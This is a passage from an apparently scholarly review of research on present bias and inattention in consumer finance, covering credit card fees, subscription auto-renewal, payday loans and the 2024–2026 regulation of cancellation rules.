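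Ru and Schoar also consider whether households short of cash might want low charges now and high ones later. If so, lenders should advertise the delayed charges clearly, because they would be part of the attraction, but the letters hide them. Among households with the same education, richer ones were offered higher late fees, which also counts against this explanation. When the federal funds rate rose, making borrowing more expensive for banks, issuers raised late and over-limit fees on cards aimed at less educated people, and the regular rate and annual fee on cards aimed at more educated people. This suggests that issuers expect to collect the hidden fees and do not include them only to discourage late payment.

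Banks have a reason to limit teaser rates and late fees, since people who don't understand what a card will cost may be unable to pay. When American states increased unemployment insurance, which makes default less likely, the share of card offers with teaser rates rose by 18.9 per cent and late fees rose by 2.7 per cent. The change was larger for less educated households.

This evidence does not show that issuers are targeting present bias in particular. A customer who never reads the back page would be just as profitable as one who reads every clause but wrongly expects to pay on time. Ru and Schoar do not try to distinguish between the two. But hiding a fee makes most sense if the issuer expects customers to overlook it. The naive borrower in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model would sign even if the penalty were in large type on the front page, because she is sure she won't have to pay it.

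### Present bias and card debt

In *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing*, Meier and Sprenger (2010) measured time preferences directly by giving low- and middle-income Americans choices between sums of money on different dates and paying them according to their answers. They then matched the answers to credit reports and tax returns. People whose answers showed present bias were more likely to have card debt, and owed more, than others with similar incomes, personal characteristics and access to credit.

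This link does not show that present bias caused the debt. In Halevy's experiment, answers given on a single day often failed to predict what the same person chose later. Someone with an urgent bill may also take the earlier payment because she needs the cash, and have card debt for the same reason. Meier and Sprenger adjust for access to credit, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. We also cannot tell from a measure of β whether a borrower foresaw her debt.

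Comparing people's repayment plans with what they later repay comes closer to testing inconsistency. In *Sticking to Your Plan*, Kuchler and Pagel (2018) used records from an online financial service whose users set targets for paying off their cards. Many failed to keep to their plans. They argue that present bias best explains this, and they measure a person's short-run impatience by how much her spending rises when she is paid. An unexpected expense can also ruin a repayment plan, but it would not explain why she spends more every payday.

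### Forgetting to pay

Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025), in *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, followed the card payments of a million Americans. Cards that work only at one shop or chain accounted for 17 per cent of all card balances in the sample but 45 per cent of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. They estimate that a clothing shop's card brings in about $65 in late fees for every $1,000 customers spend on it.

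Many of these customers had the money to pay. Among people with at least two cards, nearly half of the missed payments on store cards came in a month when the customer paid more than the minimum on another card. These customers could have moved some of that payment to the store card and avoided the fee without cutting their other spending, so present bias about money cannot explain why they didn't. They may have put off the small chore of paying a second bill, but these missed payments were more common on cards that people seldom used, which suggests that they forgot.

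Shops seem to respond to this. They were more likely to offer a card, and gave larger discounts to people who signed up, in areas where avoidable missed payments were more common. At Macy's, Nordstrom and Kohl's, average card revenue from 2022 to 2024 exceeded operating income. The discounts return some of the late fees to customers, but Robinson and colleagues argue that competition may not return all of them, because a shop has easier access to its own customers than a rival lender does.

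Customers can also learn to avoid fees. Ru and Schoar cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2008) in which cardholders paid about $14 a month in fees on average, and about 75 per cent less after four years. This drop is easier to explain if many cardholders were inattentive at first, although people might also learn about their own present bias.

### What limits on fees did

In 2009 the US Congress passed the CARD Act, which prohibits several of the penalties that Heidhues and Kőszegi describe. Card issuers may no longer charge interest on the part of a bill that the customer paid within the grace period, or apply the higher rate retroactively to the introductory period. Late fees and over-limit fees must be "reasonable and proportional" to the violation. Opponents predicted that lenders would offer less credit. Heidhues and Kőszegi agreed, but expected this to help customers who had been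 borrowing too much.

*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) measured the effects of the CARD Act across 160 million card accounts by comparing consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act did not cover. The limits on fees reduced the annual cost of borrowing by 1.6 per cent of the average balance, and by more than 5.3 per cent for people with low credit scores. Interest charges did not rise to compensate, and the amount of credit did not fall. Consumers saved an estimated $11.9 billion a year.

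Lenders did not recover the lost fees through other charges, which suggests that they had been keeping much of the money. In the simplest models of competition, they would have been using the fees to make cards cheaper, and would have raised other charges once the fees were capped. Customers also did not benefit by borrowing less, which is how Heidhues and Kőszegi had expected them to gain. The result is good evidence that caps on hidden fees can save people money, but it cannot show why customers had been paying those fees, since a cap helps both forgetful and present-biased customers.

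The Act also required monthly statements to show how much a customer would save by clearing her debt in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. Slightly more people then paid the suggested amount, but total repayments did not measurably change. If poor arithmetic were the main reason for slow repayment, the calculation should have helped more, unless few customers read it. Present bias could explain the result even if they did read it, because a customer may agree with the calculation but put off paying more until next month.

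In 2024 US regulators tried to go further and cap most late fees at $8, down from about $30. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that the cap could reduce the operating profits of department-store chains by 30 per cent on average. A federal court struck the rule down in April 2025, before it took effect.

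## Subscriptions that renew by default

DellaVigna and Malmendier knew when each gym member had stopped coming, so they could count the months she kept paying afterwards. For most subscriptions, researchers can see only the payments, which continue whether or not the customer still wants the service. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) addresses this problem by studying customers whose payment cards were replaced after expiring or going missing.

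A subscription normally renews unless the subscriber cancels it. When her card details change, however, the seller can usually no longer charge her, so the subscription ends unless she updates them. A new card gives her no reason to like the service less. If many more people leave in the month their cards change than in other months, some of them must have been paying only because staying took no effort.

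### What happens when the card changes

The data come from a large American card network and cover August 2017 to December 2021. Einav and colleagues chose ten services that sell entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, each with at least 500,000 subscribers in the data. They agreed with the network not to name the services, so they label them A to J. They selected people whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up, and followed each subscription for about two years. They ignored the first month's payment, since many people leave after what may have been a trial. The final sample has 635,021 subscriptions.

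In ordinary months, the average service lost about 2 per cent of its original subscribers. Around a card change, it lost about 8 per cent a month for two months. The drop covers two months because the data do not show exactly when the new card replaced the old one. The monthly loss rose from 1 to 15 per cent at service I, but only from 3 to 5 per cent at services C and G. At each service, the drop was about as large after 18 months as after 6.

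Some of these people may have moved the subscription to another card, which would look like a cancellation because the data do not link different accounts belonging to one person. But most customers kept using the account as before. In the three months after the change, they bought groceries just as often as in the three months before, and petrol almost as often, while their transactions overall fell by 4 per cent, as one would expect if they kept the card but let subscriptions lapse. About a fifth of all customers who left a service for two months or more came back before the study ended, so not everyone who lapsed had lost interest.

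Automatic card updates probably also cause an error in the other direction. Some sellers receive new card details without the subscriber doing anything, so the jump in cancellations leaves out people who would have left if they had needed to act.

### Two models of the same jump

To estimate what this inertia is worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues built two models. In both, v is what the service is worth to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price. It changes from month to month:

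vₜ = ρ·vₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ε is a random change that averages zero, and a ρ (rho) close to 1 means her opinion of the service tends to last. New subscribers all start with a positive v, and a third parameter, η (eta), measures how large it typically is. When η is low, most people who sign up think the service is barely worth its price. Without inertia, a subscriber would leave in the first month that v fell below zero.

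The models differ in what keeps her from leaving:

- *Inattention*: each month she considers the subscription with probability λ (lambda), and otherwise it renews without her thinking about it. When her card changes, she is certain to consider it.
- *Switching cost*: she considers the subscription every month, but cancelling takes trouble worth κ (kappa). She therefore stays until v falls below −κ. When her card changes, staying takes the same trouble, so she stays only if v is above κ.

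Einav and colleagues fitted each model separately to each service. λ averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.50, so even the most attentive group of subscribers made an active decision only every second month on average. The researchers then simulated ten years of payments with and without inertia. The table's figures for months subscribed come from the inattention model and cover only people who would have left at some point if they had paid attention.

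| Service | λ | Months subscribed | Months if fully attentive | Extra revenue, inattention | Extra revenue, switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% | 17% |
| E | 0.13 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 40% | 56% |
| A | 0.11 | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% | 149% |
| I | 0.045 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% | 213% |
| B | 0.18 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% | 259% |
| Average of all ten | 0.18 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% | 120% |

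Service B gains the most from inertia, although service I has the least attentive subscribers. Nearly everyone who signs up for B is close to indifferent and would soon leave if they were paying attention, whereas about a quarter of I's subscribers would have stayed for the full ten years anyway.

The 87 per cent average compares real subscribers with fully attentive ones, while the 120 per cent average compares automatic renewal with automatic cancellation, under which a subscriber has to make an effort every month to stay. The second average therefore includes people who would drop out of a service they still mildly liked, so it overstates what sellers would lose if cancelling simply became easy.

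### How a small chance of acting adds up

Suppose a subscriber permanently stops wanting a $10 service. Each month, before the next charge, she has an 18 per cent chance of remembering to think about it and cancelling. Her chance of still paying is 0.82⁶, or 30 per cent, after six months and 9 per cent after a year. On average she makes 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, unwanted payments. If the monthly chance is instead service I's λ of 0.045, she makes about 21 on average, and her chance of still paying after a year is 58 per cent. With service G's λ of 0.50, she makes one on average.

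Now suppose the seller must ask her every six months whether she wants to continue, and must end the subscription if she doesn't reply. Even if she loses interest just after a request, she makes 2.9 unwanted payments on average instead of 4.6. Einav and colleagues estimate that, across the ten services, this rule would remove 45 per cent of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48 per cent in the switching-cost model. In the inattention model, requiring a choice every three months would remove about two-thirds, and requiring one every year about a quarter.

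A seller's extra revenue can exceed the harm to customers. Someone who pays $10 a month for a service now worth $9 to her loses $1 a month, while the seller collects $10 that an attentive customer would have kept. The calculation also assumes that the pool of subscribers and the price are fixed. Some people who foresee their inertia will not sign up for a subscription that renews automatically, as an experiment with newspaper readers found. A seller that could no longer rely on inertia might also raise its price or offer fewer free months.

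In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, but that it is unclear how bad this is. The first claim may be too strong, because a person who does not bother to enter a new card number may still prefer keeping the service to cancelling it.

### Delay, forgetting and hassle

Neither model includes present bias, but naive subscribers who keep putting off cancelling would produce the same jump, because their payments stop without any effort when their cards are replaced.

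A present-biased subscriber could behave exactly like the one in the switching-cost model. Suppose cancelling takes trouble worth κ, and each further month costs her ℓ more than the service is worth to her. If she does not cancel today, she expects to cancel next month, so she compares κ now with β·(ℓ + κ) and waits if κ is greater than βℓ/(1 − β). When β is ½, she waits whenever κ is greater than ℓ. The subscriber in the switching-cost model does the same, because Einav and colleagues assume that she compares the trouble of cancelling with one month's loss.

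A consistent customer who looked further ahead would compare the trouble of cancelling with all the payments she could avoid. If she would pay $15 to avoid that trouble and was wasting $10 a month on the service, she would cancel at once, unless she thought she might soon want it again. The trouble of cancelling can therefore explain a long delay on its own only if it is very large or the customer does not look far ahead.

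Present bias can just as easily be mistaken for inattention. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's calculation, a naive gym member with a β of 0.7 finds cancelling easy enough to do on about one day every two months. Fitting the inattention model to her behaviour would give a λ of about 0.4, even though she had never forgotten her membership.

To tell the three explanations apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time:

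| What happens | If people forget | If cancelling is a hassle | If people put it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card changes and payments stop | More leave | More leave | More leave |
| The seller sends a reminder, but cancelling is as hard as before | More leave | No change | Little change |
| Cancelling takes one click, but nobody sends a reminder | Little change | More leave | More leave |
| A subscriber says she will cancel this month, and gets a reminder | She cancels | She cancels | She often does not |

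The last row matters most for present bias because it is the only one where hassle and delay lead to different results. Checking it requires a record of what each subscriber planned as well as what she did. Card payment records don't show plans, and Einav and colleagues do not test for delay.

They think inattention is probably the main cause, but call their evidence circumstantial. The inattention model fits slightly better than the switching-cost model for half of the services and equally well for the rest, and some of the switching costs in the second model are implausibly large. They also cite studies of Danish mortgages and of American drug insurance for the elderly, which compared the two causes directly and found inattention more important. In a consumer survey they mention, nearly 90 per cent of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average respondent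 spent more than three times her first guess. This makes forgetting more believable, though someone can misjudge the total while remembering every subscription.

The comparison with the switching-cost model gives little reason to prefer inattention to present bias. The implausibly large switching costs are evidence against plain hassle but not against procrastination, because even modest trouble can keep a naive customer paying for months. The differences between customers do not settle the question either. The 1.4 per cent of people who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow, were less attentive by the model's estimate (an average λ of 0.14, against 0.17 for the others). Einav and colleagues treat cash advances as a sign of low financial sophistication, but people with strong present bias are also likely to take expensive cash today and to put off cancelling.

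### Making it harder to leave

A seller can increase all three kinds of inertia by adding steps to cancellation. The best-known case is Amazon Prime, a subscription for fast delivery and video. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, sued Amazon in June 2023. According to its complaint, customers could join Prime with one or two clicks, but to leave they had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. On the way, Amazon reminded them of the benefits they would lose and offered them cheaper ways to stay. Amazon called the process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's epic about a long war.

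Amazon made cancelling simpler shortly before the FTC sued. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing: $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers and a $1 billion penalty. The FTC had also accused Amazon of signing people up without their clear consent, so we cannot tell how much of the settlement was for making cancelling difficult.

The six clicks needed to cancel Prime took a few minutes, and cancelling saved $14.99 a month, or about $180 a year. An attentive customer without present bias who wanted to leave would be unlikely to give up that saving to avoid the clicks. Obstacles of this size mainly keep customers who stop halfway and mean to finish later, who get distracted, or who mistake an early page for the last one. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's model, firms earn the most from naive customers when the obstacles are moderate, as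 these are.

### The law in late 2026

American regulators use the term "negative option" for any offer in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent. In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that the FTC had not properly carried out a required preliminary analysis. The decision brought back a 1973 rule that, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, covers only "prenotification" plans, in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines.

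The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026, but its announcement contained no draft text, and the agency asked whether a new rule is necessary (Regulatory Oversight, *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026). The head of its consumer protection bureau pointed out that automatic renewal can save customers trouble and prevent interruptions in service (quoted in Greenberg Traurig, *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule*, 2026). Forcing customers to choose every month would take this benefit away from those who are happy to stay.

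The FTC sues sellers under older laws, including the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires a simple way to stop recurring charges. On 2 October 2026, the FTC and two states sued a seller of contact lenses, alleging among other things that the company had not adequately explained how to cancel automatic refills, as *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* reports. Cities and states can also act on their own. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

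The UK passed a law on subscriptions in 2024, but its detailed rules have yet to take effect. In August 2026, after two delays, the government brought the start date forward from spring 2027 to January, according to TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*. Sellers will have to give clearer information before sign-up, send regular reminders and make it easier to cancel. Customers will also get 14 days to cancel after a trial or a long contract renews. *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, but in early December it was still a draft that needed approval from both Houses of Parliament.

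The British rules include remedies for both forgetting and hassle, but apply only to contracts signed after the rules take effect. A customer who has already forgotten a subscription therefore gains no right to a reminder. The draft guidance also excludes utilities, financial services and telecoms, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*.

The UK government estimates that people in the country spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they do not want (Mann 2026, *UK PM plans end to 'subscription traps'*). At the government's average of £14 a month, that is about 9.5 million subscriptions, or 6 per cent of the UK's 155 million. In Einav and colleagues' inattention model, nearly half of the average service's revenue depends on inertia. The two figures measure different things. The model's figure includes every payment after the month in which an attentive subscriber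 would have left, even if she later comes to like the service again. Many people may also say they want a subscription that they would not bother to renew.

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), dated 11 November 2026, would require sellers to remind customers before a free trial becomes a paid subscription and to obtain their active acceptance (Nordqvist, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*, 2026). The proposal treats later renewals separately. It also contains a general ban on websites and apps that deceive or manipulate customers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so they cannot take effect for customers before December 2027.

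Europe already has some rules on cancelling subscriptions. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* describes a German law requiring a cancellation button that customers can use without logging in. In France and the Netherlands, customers must be able to cancel through the same channel they used to subscribe. EU law also forbids online platforms from using deceptive designs that make leaving harder than joining.

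A cancellation button removes hassle and leaves procrastinators with less to put off, but it doesn't help customers who have forgotten they are paying. The proposal to require consent before the first charge would help with forgetting, hassle and delay, because customers would not be charged unless they agreed. However, customers who wanted to keep the service but put off accepting it would lose it.

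## How well customers foresee their own behaviour

Einav and colleagues studied existing subscribers, and DellaVigna and Malmendier studied existing gym members, so both sets of records left out anyone who stayed away because they expected to be slow to cancel. To count such people, a researcher has to observe customers before they sign up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, did this with 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper.

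### Seven offers at a paywall

The newspaper let people read ten articles a week without paying. Between May and August 2018, new readers who reached that limit, or clicked on a subscriber-only article, saw an offer of a trial subscription. Miller and colleagues randomly varied the trial's length (two or four weeks), its price (free or €0.99) and what happened when it ended. It either became a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, or stopped unless the reader chose to renew. Readers gave their payment details in both cases, and everyone who continued after the trial paid €19.99 a month for two months, then €34.99 a month. To cancel, a subscriber had to phone, write or use a contact page.

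A technical fault spoiled one of the eight combinations. For the other seven, the table shows how many readers in every 10,000 bought any contract from the newspaper, including a €2 day pass.

| When the trial ends | Length | Price | Subscribed during the trial period | Subscribed in the next 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renews | 4 weeks | Free | 25.8 | 26.5 |
| Renews | 4 weeks | €0.99 | 22.3 | 26.5 |
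| Renews | 2 weeks | Free | 22.6 | 27.6 |
| Renews | 2 weeks | €0.99 | 19.6 | 25.8 |
| Stops | 4 weeks | Free | 37.1 | 29.4 |
| Stops | 4 weeks | €0.99 | 33.3 | 30.2 |
| Stops | 2 weeks | €0.99 | 33.3 | 29.2 |

Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35 per cent. Charging €0.99 reduced it by 9 per cent, and Miller and colleagues calculate that automatic renewal put readers off about as much as a €4 price rise would have.

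For several months after the trial, the readers who were offered automatic renewal were subscribed on 20 to 38 per cent more days than the others, because many of those who had signed up did not cancel. This difference disappeared within a year, and by the twentieth month the other readers were clearly subscribed on more days. Over the whole period, automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who ever subscribed by 23 per cent. It brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader, on an average of 29 cents, but from the sixteenth month the difference in revenue could have been due to chance.

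### Who expected to be slow to cancel

To estimate how many readers foresaw their own inertia, Miller and colleagues built a model in which the newspaper is worth a fixed amount a month to each reader. Some readers always cancel when they want to. The others are inert, which means that in any month when they want to cancel, they fail to with probability φ (phi), because they forget or put it off. Inert readers are either sophisticated and know their φ, or naive and expect never to fail.

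A reader who isn't inert will accept a trial whether it ends by itself or renews automatically, and will cancel a renewing trial in time. A naive inert reader also accepts either, but keeps paying if the trial renews. A sophisticated inert reader accepts a trial that ends by itself, but refuses one that renews unless the newspaper is worth nearly its full price to her. The fall in take-up when trials renew automatically therefore indicates how many readers are sophisticated, and the number of unwilling subscribers after the trial indicates how many inert readers signed up. The rate at which these subscribers leave gives φ.

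Suppose φ is 0.85 and a reader takes a free four-week trial that renews. She wants to cancel before the first payment, but has an 85 per cent chance of making that payment, a 72 per cent chance of making the second, and so on. On average she makes 5.7 payments, which come to about €175. A sophisticated reader who ignores the trouble of signing up and cancelling should refuse the free trial unless the newspaper is worth at least €26 a month to her. A naive reader expects to pay nothing, so she accepts even if it is worth very little to her.

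Miller and colleagues estimate φ at 81 to 85 per cent, depending on which subscribers they include. This agrees well with Einav and colleagues' finding that the average subscriber makes an active decision in only 18 per cent of months, and so makes none in the other 82 per cent. Miller and colleagues also estimate that 46 to 64 per cent of readers are inert and that 83 to 92 per cent of those are sophisticated, which leaves 4 to 11 per cent of all readers who are inert without knowing it.

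### What subscriber records leave out

Counting only people who signed up would have given the opposite impression of automatic renewal. Of the 182 readers who took the two-week €0.99 trial with automatic renewal, 85 (47 per cent) were still subscribed in the two weeks after it ended, compared with 75 of the 475 (16 per cent) who took the same trial without it. Automatic renewal seems to triple the share who stay, or to multiply it by thirteen if staying means remaining a paying subscriber for at least a month. But each offer had gone to about 211,000 readers, so automatic renewal gained the newspaper only ten more subscribers in those two weeks.

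In the main estimate, naive readers are 4 per cent of all readers, but up to 20 per cent of those paying for an automatically renewed subscription in the first months at full price. Only half of the 85 people who stayed visited the newspaper's website in the two weeks after the trial, compared with 91 per cent of the 75 who had chosen to renew.

A newspaper that could recognise naive readers could offer automatic renewal only to them, as in the models of price discrimination. Miller and colleagues tested how well a newspaper could do this using people's browsing before they saw an offer. To earn the most revenue, the newspaper would offer automatic renewal to 79 per cent of readers, but naive readers would be less common in this group (3.4 per cent) than among the rest (5.4 per cent). How much a reader was likely to use the newspaper mattered far more than whether she seemed naive.

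### Foresight or distrust

A reader can refuse automatic renewal without forecasting her own behaviour, for instance because the offer makes her distrust the newspaper. Some evidence supports this. Although everyone could buy the same contracts after the trial period, readers who had been offered automatic renewal were 7 per cent less likely to subscribe in the following 20 months. Those who were subscribed at the end of those 20 months were keener readers than the subscribers in the other groups, which suggests that the offer drove some promising customers away.

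Miller and colleagues call this reaction "spite" and estimate that it is equivalent to losing 3 cents a month, or 10 cents at most. That is far too little to explain the fall in take-up, which was as large as a €4 price rise would have caused. But they assume that the reaction never fades, and infer its size mainly from subscriptions long after the trial. If readers strongly distrusted the offer when they saw it but soon forgot about it, the researchers would have counted much of that distrust as foresight.

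The effort of cancelling could also deter subscribers who are never inert. If that effort were fixed and known in advance, subscribers would either cancel on time or stay for good, but in the experiment the unwilling ones left gradually over more than a year. Effort that varies from month to month could produce this gradual decline. Miller and colleagues tried three models of this kind, and all fitted the data less well than the main one. One puts the naive share of inert readers at 13 per cent, close to the main estimate. In another, everyone faces varying effort and some people underestimate it. That model puts the share who underestimate it at 77 per cent, but the figure could be anywhere from 13 to 80 per cent. The finding that most inert readers foresee their inertia therefore depends on treating inertia mainly as a failure to act.

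The main model also leaves out partially naive readers. Suppose a reader whose true φ is 0.85 believes it is 0.5. She expects one unwanted payment on average instead of 5.7, but she would still refuse the free four-week trial unless the newspaper were worth about €12 a month to her. She would often behave like a sophisticated reader even though she greatly underestimates her inertia. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people know they may fail to cancel, but weaker evidence that they know how likely this is. It also doesn't measure present bias, because φ covers forgetting as well as delay.

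### Borrowers who expect to come back

A more direct method is to ask people for a forecast and then check it. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, did this with 1,205 customers of a payday lender in Indiana. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. The fee is typically $15 for every $100 borrowed over two weeks, or 391 per cent a year. Most borrowers soon take out another loan, which critics see as a sign that they are trapped by a debt they had expected to clear.

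Early in 2019, customers at 41 shops estimated the probability that they would take another payday loan within eight weeks. Allcott and colleagues then checked a state database that covers every payday lender. The average forecast was 70 per cent. Among the customers who received no reward for staying out of debt, 74 per cent borrowed again.

Before publishing the result, Allcott and colleagues told 103 academics, regulators and other specialists about the study, including that about 70 per cent of customers borrowed again. The specialists guessed, on average, that customers had predicted 40 per cent. That guess was closer to the truth for the least experienced quarter of customers, those with no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months, who underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. The other customers were right on average. People in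 Acland and Levy's gym experiment, by contrast, expected to visit the gym at least twice as often as they did.

A borrower may correctly foresee what she will do and still disapprove of it. To find out whether customers disapproved, Allcott and colleagues offered a reward of $100 for taking no payday loan for eight weeks, and asked each customer what guaranteed payment she would accept instead. On average, customers thought the reward would raise their chance of avoiding payday loans from 30 to 50 per cent.

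For a consistent borrower who doesn't mind risk, such a reward is worth about $40. If the reward grew from nothing to $100 one dollar at a time, she would expect a 30 per cent chance of collecting the first dollar and a 50 per cent chance of collecting the last, or 40 per cent on average. Her expected payment is $50, but the trouble of avoiding loans she would otherwise have taken offsets about $10 of that. She approves in advance of any loan she still expects to take, so she has no further reason to want the reward.

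The customers valued the reward at $52 on average, so they seem to have been willing to pay about $12 to change their own behaviour. The true figure is probably higher, because the same people valued a coin toss for $100 at only $42. Someone who dislikes risk that much would value the reward at less than $40 if she were consistent. When asked directly, 54 per cent said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and 10 per cent said they would not like it at all.

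From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the average borrower has a β of 0.74 to 0.83 and believes it is 0.76 to 0.87. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how much borrowers dislike risk. The estimates also depend on borrowers reporting their expectations honestly. If they expected the reward to have only half the effect they stated, the estimate of believed β would fall to 0.54.

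This worry has some basis, because the reward had much less effect than customers predicted. Of those offered it, 70 per cent borrowed again, compared with 74 per cent of the others. Allcott and colleagues suggest that many people forgot about it. Customers claimed only 44 per cent of the $100 gift cards they had earned, but 76 per cent of the $10 cards they received the day after the survey. People can therefore predict their ordinary borrowing well but be very wrong about how they will respond to something new.

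### What a ban or a limit would do

Allcott and colleagues used their estimates to simulate three policies and judged each by borrowers' long-run preferences. With loans capped at $500, a borrower with the estimated present bias gets 89 to 96 per cent of the benefit a consistent borrower would. Banning payday loans removes this benefit or drives her to more expensive lenders, and a lower cap on loan size also makes her worse off. Requiring her to repay by the third payday helps her in many of the simulations, because it makes her repay sooner, as she would have wanted in advance.

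A slight misjudgement can be costly in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, where the lender matches the price of delay to the borrower's impatience. In the payday simulations, by contrast, lenders charge a fixed fee and the borrower's finances change unpredictably, so she will often repay in a good fortnight and borrow again in a bad one, whatever her β. If she borrows again three times in four, and her β is 0.74 but she believes it is 0.76, her present bias can raise the burden of repaying by at most 29 per cent, and she expects 22 per cent.

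The case against a ban seems stronger than the case for limiting repeat loans. When Allcott and colleagues let borrowers' finances vary more widely, present bias had almost no effect on when people repaid, and every restriction was harmful. They found at best small gains from limits in a March 2020 version, and they conclude in the version published in 2022 that limits "might" help. The simulations assume that borrowers' only mistakes are about their future borrowing. Of the specialists, 56 per cent thought a ban would be good for borrowers, and 50 per cent thought the same of limits.

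### Beta and believed beta in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have generally found that people know less about their own present bias. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 people over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, immediately or on a later date. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had to start immediately, which implies a β of 0.83. They also predicted their later choices. Augenblick and Rabin estimate from the errors in these predictions that participants understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias, meaning that participants believed their β was about 0.98.

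*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) found more present bias in choices about effort than in choices about money. A meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer found the same contrast, with little sign of present bias in choices about money. This matters for the estimates of believed β because the pay in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment always came after the work. If someone does less today than she had planned, she may dislike immediate effort or care less about delayed pay. Researchers cannot separate the two using this experiment without assuming that β is the same for effort and money.

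Cerrone and her colleagues avoided this assumption in an online experiment that a journal accepted in May 2026. Over three days, people chose how many tasks to do, and everyone was paid on the evening of the third day. Some choices therefore paired immediate work with delayed pay, and others paired it with almost immediate pay. For money, β was between 0.95 and 1.09, indistinguishable from 1. For effort, people did 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and had predicted they would do 10 per cent fewer.

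| Choice | β | Believed β |
|---|---|---|
| Typing tasks over seven weeks | 0.83 | about 0.98 |
| Typing tasks over three days | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Payday loans | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.87 |

The three estimates of β are similar, but people's knowledge of their own β varies from almost none to almost complete. The three-day experiment is weak evidence on its own, since only 80 people were analysed and the gap between their predictions and their choices could be due to chance. Even so, it would be a mistake to apply believed β from one setting to another.

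Kuchler and Pagel tried to measure sophistication without asking for forecasts. They relied on their model's prediction that someone who knows she will be impatient later acts more patiently when she has more money available, so her spending rises less on payday. By this test, about half of their 516 users were sophisticated. The average user's card debt fell by only 25 to 30 cents for every dollar she planned to repay each month, but sophisticated users' plans predicted their repayments better. All the users had joined a service for people trying to reduce their debts, so the proportion who are sophisticated may be different among other borrowers.

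### Why foresight leads to so little commitment

Kuchler and Pagel, citing a 2015 paper by Laibson, note that few people take up costly commitment devices, although in theory someone who foresees her present bias should want one. Allcott and colleagues point out that uncertainty is one likely reason, because a person who may have a good reason to change her plan does not want to be fined for it.

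The earlier gym example, in which effort is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $20, shows how strong this effect can be. When visits are free, the sophisticated customer with a β of ½ goes only if the effort costs less than $6, but in advance she wants to go whenever it costs less than the $12 benefit. A $6 fine for each missed visit would make her do that. Averaged over all occasions, the extra visits would be worth $0.90 to her, but she would pay $2.40 in fines because she would still stay at home 40 per cent of the time. She therefore refuses the contract, and in this example she would refuse a fine of any size.

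If the effort always cost $10, she would never go to the gym without the threat of a fine, and any fine above $4 would always get her there. She would gain $2 a visit and never pay the fine, so she would gladly agree to it. A customer may therefore see her own present bias clearly and still want no penalty, because her days are too unpredictable. With a reward, she doesn't risk having to pay, which may be why the payday borrowers were willing to pay extra for a reward.

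People who sign commitment contracts may understand themselves less well than those who refuse. Suppose the effort always costs $10 and the customer's β is ½, but she thinks it is 0.75. She expects a $3 fine to be enough to make her go, since she thinks she would then go whenever the effort costs less than $12. In fact she goes only if it costs less than $9, so she stays at home and pays the fine every time.

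*When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which something similar may have happened. People with low incomes could open a savings account with a payment plan and a penalty they set themselves for breaking it. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55 per cent of account holders broke their plans and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour.

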